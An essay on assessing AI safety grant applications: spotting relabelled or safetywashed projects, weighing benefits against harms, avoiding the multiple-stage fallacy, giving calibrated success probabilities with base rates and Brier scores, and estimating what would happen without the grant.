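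An evaluator can spot relabelling by reading the list of tasks with the theme's vocabulary struck out. If the benchmark researcher would spend the six months the same way for a company that wanted to debug its products, the safety theme has not affected the project. The project may still be relevant, since old work can bear on a new problem, but the applicant has to show this in the path to impact. The evaluator can also compare the application with the applicant's earlier papers and proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund limits relabelling by requiring anyone who applies to several of its 2026 rounds to submit a distinct project to each, with its own budget and plan for impact.

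### Capability gains presented as safety

Relabelling can do harm as well as waste money when the work makes AI systems more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word to mean presenting improvements in general capability as progress in safety, and proposes a way to detect it.

Researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics, common sense and medical questions, and combined them into one capability score per model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their rankings on safety benchmarks. If more capable models nearly always do better on a safety test, a company can improve its result just by training a larger model.

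Some tests that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68, so by this measure the two alignment tests were hardly distinct from capability tests.

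A property can still be important when the correlation is high. A model that understands instructions better may really cause fewer accidents. But safety money spent on raising the score may pay for improvements that ordinary development would have delivered anyway. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. Their figures come from older models such as Llama-3 70B, but anyone can repeat the calculation with current ones. They urged the makers of new safety benchmarks to publish the correlation. ARM Fund lists work that could easily contribute to safetywashing among the harms it tries to avoid funding.

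The benchmark researcher could run a version of this check. Some interpretability tools use a language model to describe what they find, so their scores may rise simply because the language model got better. Running the same tool with a weaker and a stronger language model would show how much the choice of model affects the score.

### Large stakes, best cases and missing harms

Some applicants use the relevance section to describe how terrible an AI catastrophe would be. A funder of AI safety already believes this and needs to know what share of the danger the project would remove. Sentences that any applicant could paste in unchanged don't help an evaluator choose between applications, so the evaluator can cross them out and see what is left.

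Sometimes the remaining argument is a series of plausible steps with no estimate of how large any of the effects are. A reader of Van Nostrand's post made such an argument for her vegan nutrition project. The reader argued that many people who work on humanity's survival are rationalists, many rationalists are vegan, and badly nourished people have less energy, so the project's tests slightly improve humanity's chances. The reader thought an honest estimate of those chances might either win Van Nostrand a grant or convince her to apply elsewhere.

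Describing the best case is reasonable when a funder is looking for rare successes, as EA Funds is with its Transformative AI Fund. It becomes exaggeration when the applicant leaves out the other outcomes. A project with a 2% chance of being worth 100 units, and otherwise worth nothing, is worth 2 units on average, so an applicant who describes only the 100 overstates its value fiftyfold. A plan in which nothing goes wrong is a sign of this. An applicant can avoid the problem by giving a middling outcome as well as an excellent one. For the benchmark, the middling outcome is either one outside user or none. In the best case out of a hundred, most of the field might adopt it as the standard test.

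The same calculation should subtract possible harm. If success would lower the risk by *B* in one way and raise it by *H* in another, the project's relevance is *R* = *B* − *H*, which can be negative. For example, a tool that reveals why a model fails might also help a company build a stronger model sooner. ARM Fund is particularly concerned about work that speeds up AI progress. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5, and a project needs an average of around 2.5 to 3 to get funding.

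Harms that an application leaves out are hard to spot because the evaluator has no sentence to question. It helps to ask who else would want the result and what they would do with it. The benchmark researcher can answer in advance by writing that AI companies might use the tests to choose tools for improving their models, and by acknowledging uncertainty about how large this effect would be.

### When multiplying doubts misleads

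A scrupulous applicant can also make a sound project look worthless by multiplying the probabilities of many steps between the project and its effect on existential risk. Six steps at 50% each leave a chance of 1 in 64. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

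One mistake is to judge the later stages by how things look today. People should instead imagine a world in which the earlier stages have already gone well, which is often quite different. Suppose AI researchers are equally likely to be eager for common tests or indifferent to them, and the benchmark's path has three stages. Each stage has a 90% chance of success if researchers are eager and a 10% chance if they are indifferent. Judged from today, each stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three succeed is 36.5%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. Success at the first stage is strong evidence that researchers are eager, so the second then has an 82% chance, and if that succeeds too, the third has an 89% chance.

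People also forget other routes to the same result. Van Nostrand's nutrition project led a number of prominent people in effective altruism to get tested, mainly because they read her post about iron and arranged tests themselves. She didn't foresee this, so a chain that included only the tests she offered would have missed most of the benefit. People are also reluctant to give a link a probability of 95% or 99%, so each extra link lowers the product, and someone who wants a low estimate can get one by adding links.

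The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason in this way, and called a calculation by Jeff Kaufman an especially bad example. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier steps, saw only one serious route to revival, and had wanted the answer to be high. He conceded that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He still defended the method because it makes people think through the steps and works well for estimating how many visitors to a website will buy something.

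The method is weakest where its probabilities haven't been measured. A shop can measure how many visitors pass each step, but nobody has measured how often a better interpretability tool prevents a catastrophe. The multiplication is correct if every link is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier links held. The objection is right when either condition fails, or when someone has split one doubt into several. An applicant can test for splitting by merging two neighbouring links and estimating them as one. If the merged estimate is much higher than the product of the original two, the original figures were probably too low. The problem mostly doesn't affect the benchmark application, because its relevance claim has only one doubtful link. Adding four more guesses to that claim would provide hardly any information.

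Applicants have more reason to make the reverse mistake, which is the subject of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone who lists ten independent ways for a project to succeed, and gives each a modest-sounding 10% chance, will calculate a 65% chance that at least one will work.

### Who should argue the last links

If a funder aims to prevent extinction, somebody has to judge whether a project's results, such as better interpretability tools, would make a catastrophe less likely. Otherwise the money may go to good science that has no bearing on that aim.

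The grantmaker is often in a better position to do this than the applicant. Hazell says a grantmaker's job normally includes forming views on which threats matter most and which parts of the problem deserve priority. A grantmaker can also apply one view to every interpretability proposal, so that applicants don't gain an advantage by describing the same final steps more grandly. Deena Mousa, who works on global health at Coefficient Giving, takes a similar approach. Her programme is unlikely to fund research without a clear path to real-world impact, but it does not expect applicants to quantify that impact.

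Someone other than the applicant can sometimes explain how a project bears on existential risk. A friend of Van Nostrand's organised community events for enjoyment and felt bad about justifying them in terms of existential risk. Several people thought the events helped those working on such risks, and Van Nostrand suggests letting people like these explain why. They have no salary at stake, though applicants will tend to pick supporters who think well of the project.

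Prompting applicants to think about the last links may be useful even if they don't have to write them down. Van Nostrand says that nudges towards a larger vision have been good for her, because without them she would probably be too much of a dilettante, but that demands for one pushed her to fake it. One reader told her that ChatGPT had been good at putting an existing vision into suitably grand prose. She wanted such tools kept out of grantmaking, because they can make a case look reasoned when it isn't. If an applicant can generate a fluent account of the last links in a minute, an evaluator can learn very little about the applicant from it.

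If applicants leave these links to the funder, projects that address dangers the funder already takes seriously do have an advantage. An applicant whose project addresses an unfamiliar danger may be the only person who can explain it, and then has to argue every step from the project to existential risk and say which steps are guesses.

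## Giving a calibrated probability of success

The revised application gives a 50% chance of outside use if the researcher publishes the benchmark. The first draft gives publication an 80% chance. Someone's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance happen. To make a plausibly calibrated estimate, the researcher defines success, looks up how often similar projects achieved it, and only then considers what is special about this one.

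### Defining success

Success needs a definition that someone else can check. "Complete the benchmark" is too vague. A better definition is "By 31 July 2027, anyone can download and run all 200 tests, and I have published results for at least three interpretability tools."

Grantmakers also have trouble writing predictions that can be checked. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed the forecasts that staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, attached to their grant recommendations. The form asked for a probability, an event and a deadline, preferably a calendar date. Even so, staff marked 115 predictions as "not assessed", some because the wording was too unclear to tell whether the event had happened. Another 57 had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false. Forecasters can make a prediction about quality easier to check by naming a judge, as one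 did by giving a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the work "very good" after two years.

A checkable definition of success will miss some things of value. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* follows up on more than 70 small grants made by the blogger Scott Alexander. One paid for a campaign to bring a new voting method to Seattle's primaries. The city council put a rival reform on the same ballot, and the rival narrowly won. Alexander could not decide whether to call this a success. By a definition fixed in advance, the campaign failed, and a forecaster should score it as a failure even if the grant did some good.

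### Finding comparable projects

The base rate is how often comparable past projects succeeded. The benchmark researcher looks for projects in which one or two people with a small grant promised a public set of tests or data within a year. A list of grants is a better source than a list of published benchmarks, because people who abandon a project publish nothing. The researcher finds twelve such grants and learns from a few emails that five of the projects delivered the promised work on time, a base rate of 42%.

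Twelve cases give only a rough idea of the true rate. The method Prieto uses for his error bars puts it between about 22% and 65%, with 90% confidence. The draft's 80% is well above that range.

Looking up the cases is more reliable than recalling them from memory. Before a trial of radiotherapy for melanoma that had spread to the brain, hospitals forecast how many patients they could recruit. Only 4 of 17 came within 50% of the number they actually recruited, according to *Accrual to a randomised trial of adjuvant whole brain radiotherapy*, and those that consulted their records did better than those that relied on memory. Most hospitals lowered their forecasts when they signed contracts, and the lower forecasts were generally more accurate.

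There are almost no published base rates for small AI safety grants. The closest is a review by Nuño Sempere (2021), *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. It covers two of the fund's rounds, from November 2018 and April 2019, so grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere set aside five grants because of a possible conflict of interest and looked into the other 23, worth $803,650 in total, mostly through brief online searches. He judged that six had been more successful than expected, five had been as successful as expected, three had fallen short of hopes, and three had failed. He found very little information about the remaining six.

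Sempere gives a success rate of 30% to 40%. Of the 23 grants, eleven (48%) at least met expectations, and they received 41% of the money. They make up 65% of the grants he could judge, and if the six grants with unknown outcomes had also gone well, the rate would be 74%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how one interprets a lack of information about a grant. Sempere was at first inclined to take it as a sign of failure, but when he followed up some cases, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

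His categories also compare results with expectations, and a grant can meet expectations because they were low, so the benchmark researcher cannot use the categories to estimate how often people deliver on time. Some of the grants were far from technical research, such as $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. But the average grant was about $35,000, close to what the benchmark researcher wants, and the review doesn't support the idea that four in five such projects succeed.

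Individual cases also support this. *Review of past grants*, a forum post, describes $100,000 that the fund gave a company in 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI. Almost two years later, the post's author could find no trace of the game. The fund's main evaluator for the grant replied that this is the default outcome of almost any such early-stage project. A colleague still believed that the grantee had put in the promised hours.

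Commenters complained that the fund published so little about how its grants turned out. Applicants may soon have more information, because EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on its new Transformative AI Fund, the first before the end of 2026.

### Adjusting the base rate

The researcher has a working pilot, but it raises the estimate only from 42% to 45%, because most of the earlier projects that ran late had one too. Nine of the twelve earlier projects had a pilot, and four of those nine delivered on time. That is 44%, which the researcher rounds to 45%.

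The same check works for any other strength. Every applicant can list reasons why their project is better than average, and so could the people who missed their deadlines. A strength justifies a higher probability only if it was more common among the projects that succeeded. Experience may pass this test. Sempere thought that grantees who had done the same kind of work before did significantly better. Alexander was disappointed to find that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, scrappy startups. He also found that applicants who wrote well tended to be good bets, though he admits that being a writer may bias him. Both men were reporting impressions, and neither published a count.

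Likewise, the researcher should lower the estimate only for weaknesses that the base rate doesn't already reflect. This is their first benchmark and they will be working alone, but most of the twelve projects were also first attempts by one person, so the base rate already includes those difficulties. If the researcher were also planning to take a month off for a wedding, that would be a reason to go below 45%.

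### Milestones and a range of outcomes

With only a single probability of success, the funder has nothing to check until the project ends. The researcher therefore also gives a 70% chance of completing an interim dataset of 80 tests by the end of the third month.

The researcher can check the two figures against each other. If the full benchmark cannot be ready on time without the interim dataset, the chance of finishing on time after reaching the milestone is 0.45 divided by 0.70, or 64%. The researcher should imagine having the interim dataset at the end of April and ask whether 64% sounds right. If it sounds much too low, either the 70% is too high or the 45% is too low.

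Missing the deadline is also different from producing nothing. The researcher thinks it 30% likely that the benchmark will come out up to six months late and 25% likely that they will never finish it. The running example gives a late benchmark no value, to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real funder might think it worth nearly as much as a punctual one. The application could now read:

> I think there is a 45% chance that I will publish the full benchmark by 31 July 2027, a 30% chance that I will finish up to six months late, and a 25% chance that I will not finish. The full benchmark means 200 tests that anyone can download and run, plus results for at least three tools. Five of the twelve similar projects I looked up delivered on time. I have a working pilot, but so did most of them. There is a 70% chance that I will publish the first 80 tests by 30 April.

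Numbers are useful here because words are vague. According to an internal guide that Prieto quotes, "seems likely" could mean a 55% chance or a 90% chance.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of how good a forecast was is the Brier score. For a single event it is

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. To score many forecasts, one takes the average.

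| Stated chance | Score if the project succeeds | Score if it fails | Average if the true chance is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 45% | 0.3025 | 0.2025 | 0.2475 |

If the project succeeds, the exaggerated forecast scores much better than the honest one, which does better only on average. When the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term comes from the project's uncertainty, which the forecaster can't change. The second is the square of the exaggeration, so the average score is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Overstating the chance by 35 points adds 0.1225 to the average score, while overstating it by 5 points adds only 0.0025.

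The honest 45% forecast also scores only slightly better than a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the project succeeds. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still know very little about which projects will succeed.

Applicants can use the score without involving a funder. Someone who writes down twenty small predictions about their own work, such as finishing a piece of code by Friday, will find out within a month or two whether the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

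### How well people forecast their own projects

The most thorough test comes from medicine. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials. The 740 who answered gave separate probabilities that their trial would produce a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, recruit all the patients it needed, and close by the date in the public register. The team then waited for the outcomes, which became available for a different number of trials on each question.

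The last column of the table gives the score for ignoring everything about the particular trial and always stating the general success rate.

| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| On-time completion | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

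The investigators predicted recruitment and timing worse than someone who answered 50% to everything. A third of them were at least 90% sure of finishing on time. Their forecasts of scientific results were somewhat informative. Given one trial that produced a significant result and one that did not, the investigator of the successful trial had stated the higher probability about three times in four. Their forecasts of on-time completion were hardly better than chance at distinguishing trials that finished on time from those that did not.

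The base rate for timing was itself too high. Benjamin and colleagues calculated it from 7,327 trials that had listed a completion date, and 27.3% of those had finished on time. This left out late trials that were still running, which probably explains part of the gap. The benchmark researcher would make the same mistake if they counted only finished projects.

Five in six investigators did not reply, although those who did resembled a random sample of the others in most respects. The criteria were so strict that a trial that closed a day late counted as a failure. Nobody paid the investigators for accuracy, and some may have wanted to sound confident. But no grant depended on their answers, so they had less reason to exaggerate than an applicant has. Having a stake in the trials may not fully explain their optimism. Benjamin and colleagues cite a smaller study of neurologists in which people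 running a trial were no more hopeful about the treatment than outside experts.

Machine-learning researchers are more similar to the people who apply for AI safety grants. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 25%. Predicting acceptance is a different skill from predicting whether one will finish a piece of work, because acceptance depends on reviewers, who disagree with one another. But the acceptance rate at such conferences is well known, and most authors evidently thought their own paper's chances were much better.

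### How well grantmakers forecast

Grantmakers did better. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants and scored 743 of them as true or false. Each band in the table includes its upper limit, so a prediction of exactly 80% belongs to the 70–80% band.

| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
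| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

In most probability bands, predictions came true about as often as forecast. In the top band, however, only five of eight near-certain predictions came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time. But Prieto noticed the pattern only after looking at all ten bands, and he calls the whole analysis exploratory. Staff at least gave such high probabilities rarely, in about 1% of scored predictions.

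The staff's average Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. They were well calibrated but much worse at predicting which events would happen. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas predicting which events will happen takes research, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

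The results may make the staff look more accurate than they were, because the person who made a prediction usually also scored it and could have read ambiguous outcomes in their own favour without noticing. Another 487 predictions, many of them about grants up for renewal, were overdue for scoring and may differ from the scored ones. The forecasters also had a small stake in the predictions, because these were part of a document recommending the grant.

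Coefficient Giving reports that its grantmakers still often make such predictions, but it does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) gives more recent figures from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mainly funds global health. Of GiveWell's 198 resolved forecasts, those above 50% were slightly too high and those below 50% slightly too low. GiveWell's researchers also concluded that they and the organisations they fund are often too optimistic about timelines.

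Deadlines were also the weak point for the trial investigators, and Alexander writes that "everything takes ten times longer than people expect". An applicant who has time to research only one part of the forecast should therefore research how long similar projects take.

### Why scoring does not secure honesty

A funder that announces it will score applicants' probabilities may still get inflated ones, because the proof that honesty is the best policy assumes that forecasters care only about their score. Suppose the funder supports every project with a stated chance of at least 60% and later publishes the applicants' Brier scores. A researcher who believes 45% and writes 45% gets nothing. If they write 60%, they get $45,000 and an expected score of 0.27, only 0.0225 worse than if they had been honest.

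*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to get honest forecasts from someone who also cares about the decision. For example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to predict rain. Boutilier's solution is a payment that, added to the forecaster's private benefit, works like a proper score. The mayor compensates the forecaster for what he loses when the ceremony is held in the park.

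For grants, this would mean compensating people for being turned down. If a grant is worth $10,000 more to an applicant than their next-best option, the funder would owe roughly that much to everyone who lost the grant by forecasting honestly. In a round with 800 applications and 60 grants, like the Alignment Project's first, the total would be about $7.4 million, and the payments would attract many new applicants. The funder would also need to know how much each applicant wanted the grant. Boutilier shows that if it can only estimate this, it can limit exaggeration but cannot in general eliminate it. His model also assumes that everyone eventually learns the outcome, whatever the decision, but nobody finds out whether an unfunded researcher would have met the July deadline.

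A disinterested adviser has no stake in the grant, but paying for accurate forecasts can give the adviser a reason to recommend predictable projects. Suppose the adviser recommends one project, forecasts its chance of success and earns more for a lower (better) Brier score. An honest forecast scores 0.2475 on average for the benchmark and about 0.01 for a dull report that is 99% certain to appear. The adviser therefore earns more on average by recommending the report, even if nobody needs it.

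Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that this problem is general. A payment rule that never rewards a bad recommendation can give the adviser a positive reason to be honest about which project is best and how much value the funder can expect from it, but not about the probability of a particular outcome. They also show that every such rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project's value. An adviser who owns shares wants the funder to choose well. If the price rises with each share, the number the adviser buys reveals what they think a share is worth.

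A funder could sell shares that each pay $100 if the benchmark comes out on time, with the first costing $1, the second $2 and so on. An adviser who thinks the chance is 45% will buy 45 shares. But an applicant with the same belief who has to look 60% confident to win $45,000 will buy fifteen more, at a total expected loss of $120. The funder could sell bigger shares to make exaggerating more expensive, but then honest applicants would need enough savings to cover their losses if the benchmark was late.

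Asking for forecasts on several projects at once creates another problem, because forecasts about the rejected projects are never tested. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that no scoring rule that treats all options alike can guarantee that a decision-maker who picks the option with the best forecast gets the one she would really prefer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) presents a way round this with two or more forecasters. The decision-maker scores them against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss, and judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it. In equilibrium, she then chooses the best option. This could work for a panel of outsiders, but an applicant would willingly accept a losing score to get the grant.

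Scores are still useful for finding out who forecasts well, especially if a funder keeps them across grant rounds.

### When the honest figure is low

Applicants may worry that a figure like 45% will get a good but risky project rejected. Whether a funder should reject it depends on how much success would be worth. With the revised figures for outside use and for dependence on the grant, a successful benchmark would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units. A funder willing to pay $500,000 per unit should support it at any chance of success above 36%, so an honest 45% is enough. If the funder's limit is $300,000 per unit, the chance has to be at least 60%, and a researcher who honestly reports 45% will not get the grant. That is hard on the researcher, but the money then goes to a project that would do more good with it, as the funder wants.

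A project can meet the same bar with a much lower probability of success. Suppose another applicant also asks for $45,000, for work that has a 5% chance of success and would be worth 20 units. If half of that value depends on the grant, the grant's expected value is 0.5 units, so the funder pays $90,000 per unit, less than a quarter of the price of the benchmark. Such an applicant should state the size of the benefit next to the probability, because 5% looks hopeless by itself.

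Funders that make risky bets also expect many failures. Sempere found a success rate of 30% to 40% disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the Long-Term Future Fund was taking the right amount of risk. A fund whose grants nearly all succeed is probably turning down some risky projects worth funding.

An evaluator who is used to inflated probabilities may mark down an honest one too. Giving the base rate helps. If the applicant reports that five of twelve similar projects delivered on time, the evaluator can see that an estimate of 45% is slightly above average and has less reason to discount it. An evaluator in a hurry may still notice only that 45% is lower than other applicants' figures.

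Very low probabilities are also the hardest to check. An applicant who writes 4% instead of 2% doubles the project's claimed expected value, but the exaggeration worsens their average Brier score by 0.0004. It would take hundreds of similar projects to show which figure was right. For a long shot, a forecast about an early step is often more informative. For example, an applicant might give a 60% chance that a first experiment will show within two months whether the idea can work at all.

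## Estimating what would happen without the grant

The first draft of the benchmark application implies a counterfactual share of 1.0, meaning that the work would not happen without the grant. That claim covers four separate questions: whether the applicant would do the work anyway, perhaps more slowly; whether another funder would pay for it; whether someone else would do similar work; and what the applicant would do with the time instead. Separate answers are easier to defend than one sweeping claim, and they can be combined into a number.

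### Working out the share

The researcher has sent the same proposal to a second funder, which supported about three in ten similar proposals last year, so they put the chance of full funding there at 30%. If that funder refuses, they will take a job and either build the benchmark in the evenings or drop it. They built the pilot at weekends, which suggests they would carry on, but they abandoned an earlier project when the money ran out. They think carrying on is slightly more likely than not, so they put the overall chance of a part-time version at 40%. They count that version as worth half as much as a full-time one because it would be half as likely to be ready by the deadline.

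| Without the grant | Chance | Share of the value that arrives anyway | Chance × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another funder pays in full | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| The researcher builds it part time | 40% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing happens | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.5 |

Half of the value would be produced without the grant, so the counterfactual share is 0.5. The formula (*p* − *q*)/*p* gives the same answer, where *p* is the chance of success with the grant and *q* is the chance without it. Here *p* is 45%, and *q* is 0.3 × 45% plus 0.4 × 22.5%, or 22.5%.

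The table assumes that nobody else would build a similar benchmark, because the researcher has asked around and found no one planning to. If there were a 20% chance that another team would publish an equally good one in the same months, with or without this grant, the grant would be wasted in a fifth of cases and the share would fall to 0.4. If the other team finished a year later, the grant would still let people use a benchmark a year sooner.

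The application could now read:

> Another funder is considering this proposal, and I think there is a 30% chance it will pay in full. If it refuses, I will take a job. I would then be slightly more likely than not to continue in the evenings, which would roughly halve my chance of finishing by July. I know of nobody else who is planning a similar benchmark. I think about half of the expected benefit depends on your grant.

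### Freed money and lost jobs

This calculation leaves out what the second funder does with the money it saves. In the 30% of cases where that funder would have paid, the grant leaves it $45,000 to put into its next-best project. If that project is worth 60% as much as the benchmark, the grant gets credit for another 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the share rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

The same arithmetic applies to large charities. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) describes a charity that spends $1 million on mosquito nets. Without the charity, the British aid ministry would have spent $500,000 on nets, but it now spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity's counterfactual impact is $1 million, minus the $500,000 of nets it displaced, plus $250,000 for the ministry's other project, or $750,000 worth of nets.

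An organisation can also request a grant for the project that funders will like best, even if it might have paid for that project itself, and spend the savings on something less valuable. The Long-Term Future Fund faced this possibility when the AI company Conjecture asked for $72,827 to run a workshop for Japanese researchers. Partly for this reason, and partly because of concerns about the company, the fund manager estimated the grant's cost-effectiveness at about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. He did not claim that this discount was particularly reliable.

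A second correction accounts for the job the researcher would do without the grant. In the 70% of cases where the second funder refuses, the researcher would have a paid job. Suppose six months in that job would do a fifth as much for AI safety as the benchmark is expected to do. Subtracting the value of this lost work, 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, lowers the share from 0.68 to 0.54. All these inputs are guesses, so the researcher leaves the figure at 0.5.

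The corrections nearly cancel only because of the numbers chosen here. If the job did as much good as the benchmark, we would subtract 0.7, and the grant would do very slightly more harm than good. If the job would have helped a company build dangerous systems faster, its value would be negative, and keeping the researcher out of it would add to the grant's value.

Applicants who would take another job without the grant should count only what they would add beyond whoever would otherwise be hired, since an employer who loses one candidate usually hires another. In Sempere's example, seven qualified applicants with nothing else to do apply for one position, and the counterfactual impact of each is zero.

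### What rejected scientists go on to do

The best-known evidence comes from US health research. Expert panels score applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mostly funds them in order of score until the money runs out. Applicants just above the cut-off should therefore be about as good as those just below it. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compares these two groups, using all applications for the agency's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies that the scientists would have published about fourteen papers without the grant.

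Jacob and Lefgren suggest that research funding is a competitive market, in which a scientist who loses one grant finds another. If this were equally true of the benchmark, and only about 7% of its value depended on the grant, the price per unit would rise from $400,000 to about $3 million. But their estimate is most informative about applicants near the cut-off, and the number of papers shows little about their importance.

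Later studies of younger scientists also found little effect on output. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for British awards, weighting them to make the two groups similar. It found no significant difference in publications or citations, although the winners went on to raise much more research money. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* found that a Russian competition for young medical scientists had no detectable effect on articles or citations either. It also reviewed earlier studies, none of which had assigned grants at random, and found that their estimated effects varied considerably, up to about six extra articles for a group of physicists.

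Recipients often give a very different answer. Fast Grants gave scientists money quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its organisers then surveyed them. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. One recipient was a Yale team that developed a saliva test for the virus. Their own school had not funded them in time, although the university has an endowment of over $30 billion.

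People who have just received money have a reason to tell the giver that it was essential. Still, their answers can be true even if Jacob and Lefgren are right, because Jacob and Lefgren measured everything a scientist published, while Fast Grants asked about one project. A scientist who drops a rejected project and writes other papers instead will show no loss of output. An AI safety funder therefore has to ask what those other papers would have been about. If the benchmark researcher would have studied something unrelated to safety, the other papers would not replace the proposed project, however many there were.

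### Researchers who live on the grant

Most scientists in these studies had an employer. A professor who loses a grant usually keeps a salary, an office and some other projects, while an independent researcher may lose the income they live on. The 7% is therefore probably much too low for someone like the benchmark researcher. But an independent researcher who has to take another job may do some good there, so the second correction matters more for them than for professors.

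Some evidence also suggests that job security affects how researchers respond to grants. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academics how a hypothetical grant would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on academics without tenure. This is a reason not to assume that independent researchers behave like professors, but it can't show how they do behave, because all the respondents were academics describing what they would do.

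For AI safety, the main evidence is what people say about themselves. The training programme MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 round what they might have done otherwise, and allowed several answers. MATS reports that 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% named the same with a mentor, so between 24% and 37% thought they might have worked in the field anyway. A technology company that did not work on alignment was named by 21%. The programme had already accepted these people, and their answers were hypothetical. MATS later surveyed 123 alumni, and warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer and that their opinions about the programme's effect are not a controlled estimate.

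Nobody appears to have published a systematic follow-up of rejected AI safety applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes disguised versions of applications that fund managers narrowly accepted or rejected, but its purpose was to show donors what more money would buy. Anecdotally, many people who didn't get funding or jobs in the field became software engineers or found short-term grants for further training, and a few started a master's degree or a PhD.

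MATS has the records for a better study. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, roughly 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. Comparing the later careers of applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an offer, as Jacob and Lefgren did with grant applicants, would give an estimate of the program's effect. That estimate would still reveal little about the strongest applicants, who may achieve the most but may also be the most likely to enter the field without MATS.

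With so little evidence, a careful person could put the benchmark's counterfactual share anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The price per unit is roughly $670,000 at 0.3 and $250,000 at 0.8, a difference large enough to change many funders' decisions.

### The applicant's bind

Applicants who answer these questions honestly can lose the grant. Suppose a funder will pay at most $300,000 per unit. If it believes that everything depends on the grant, the price is $200,000 and it will accept the benchmark. At a share of 0.5, the price is $400,000 and it will refuse. Some funders state this penalty openly. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* (2022), the programme was less likely to support people who could get equivalent support elsewhere. That is a sensible way to use a limited budget, but it also gives applicants a reason not to mention their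 other options.

The penalty is largest for the most committed people. Someone who would work on the benchmark every evening without pay has a lower counterfactual share than someone who would drop it without the grant. In one survey of MATS alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. If a funder turned such people away, applicants would soon stop admitting that they would work unpaid. The policy might also encourage them to make themselves more dependent on the grant, for instance by quitting a job before applying or by not approaching other funders.

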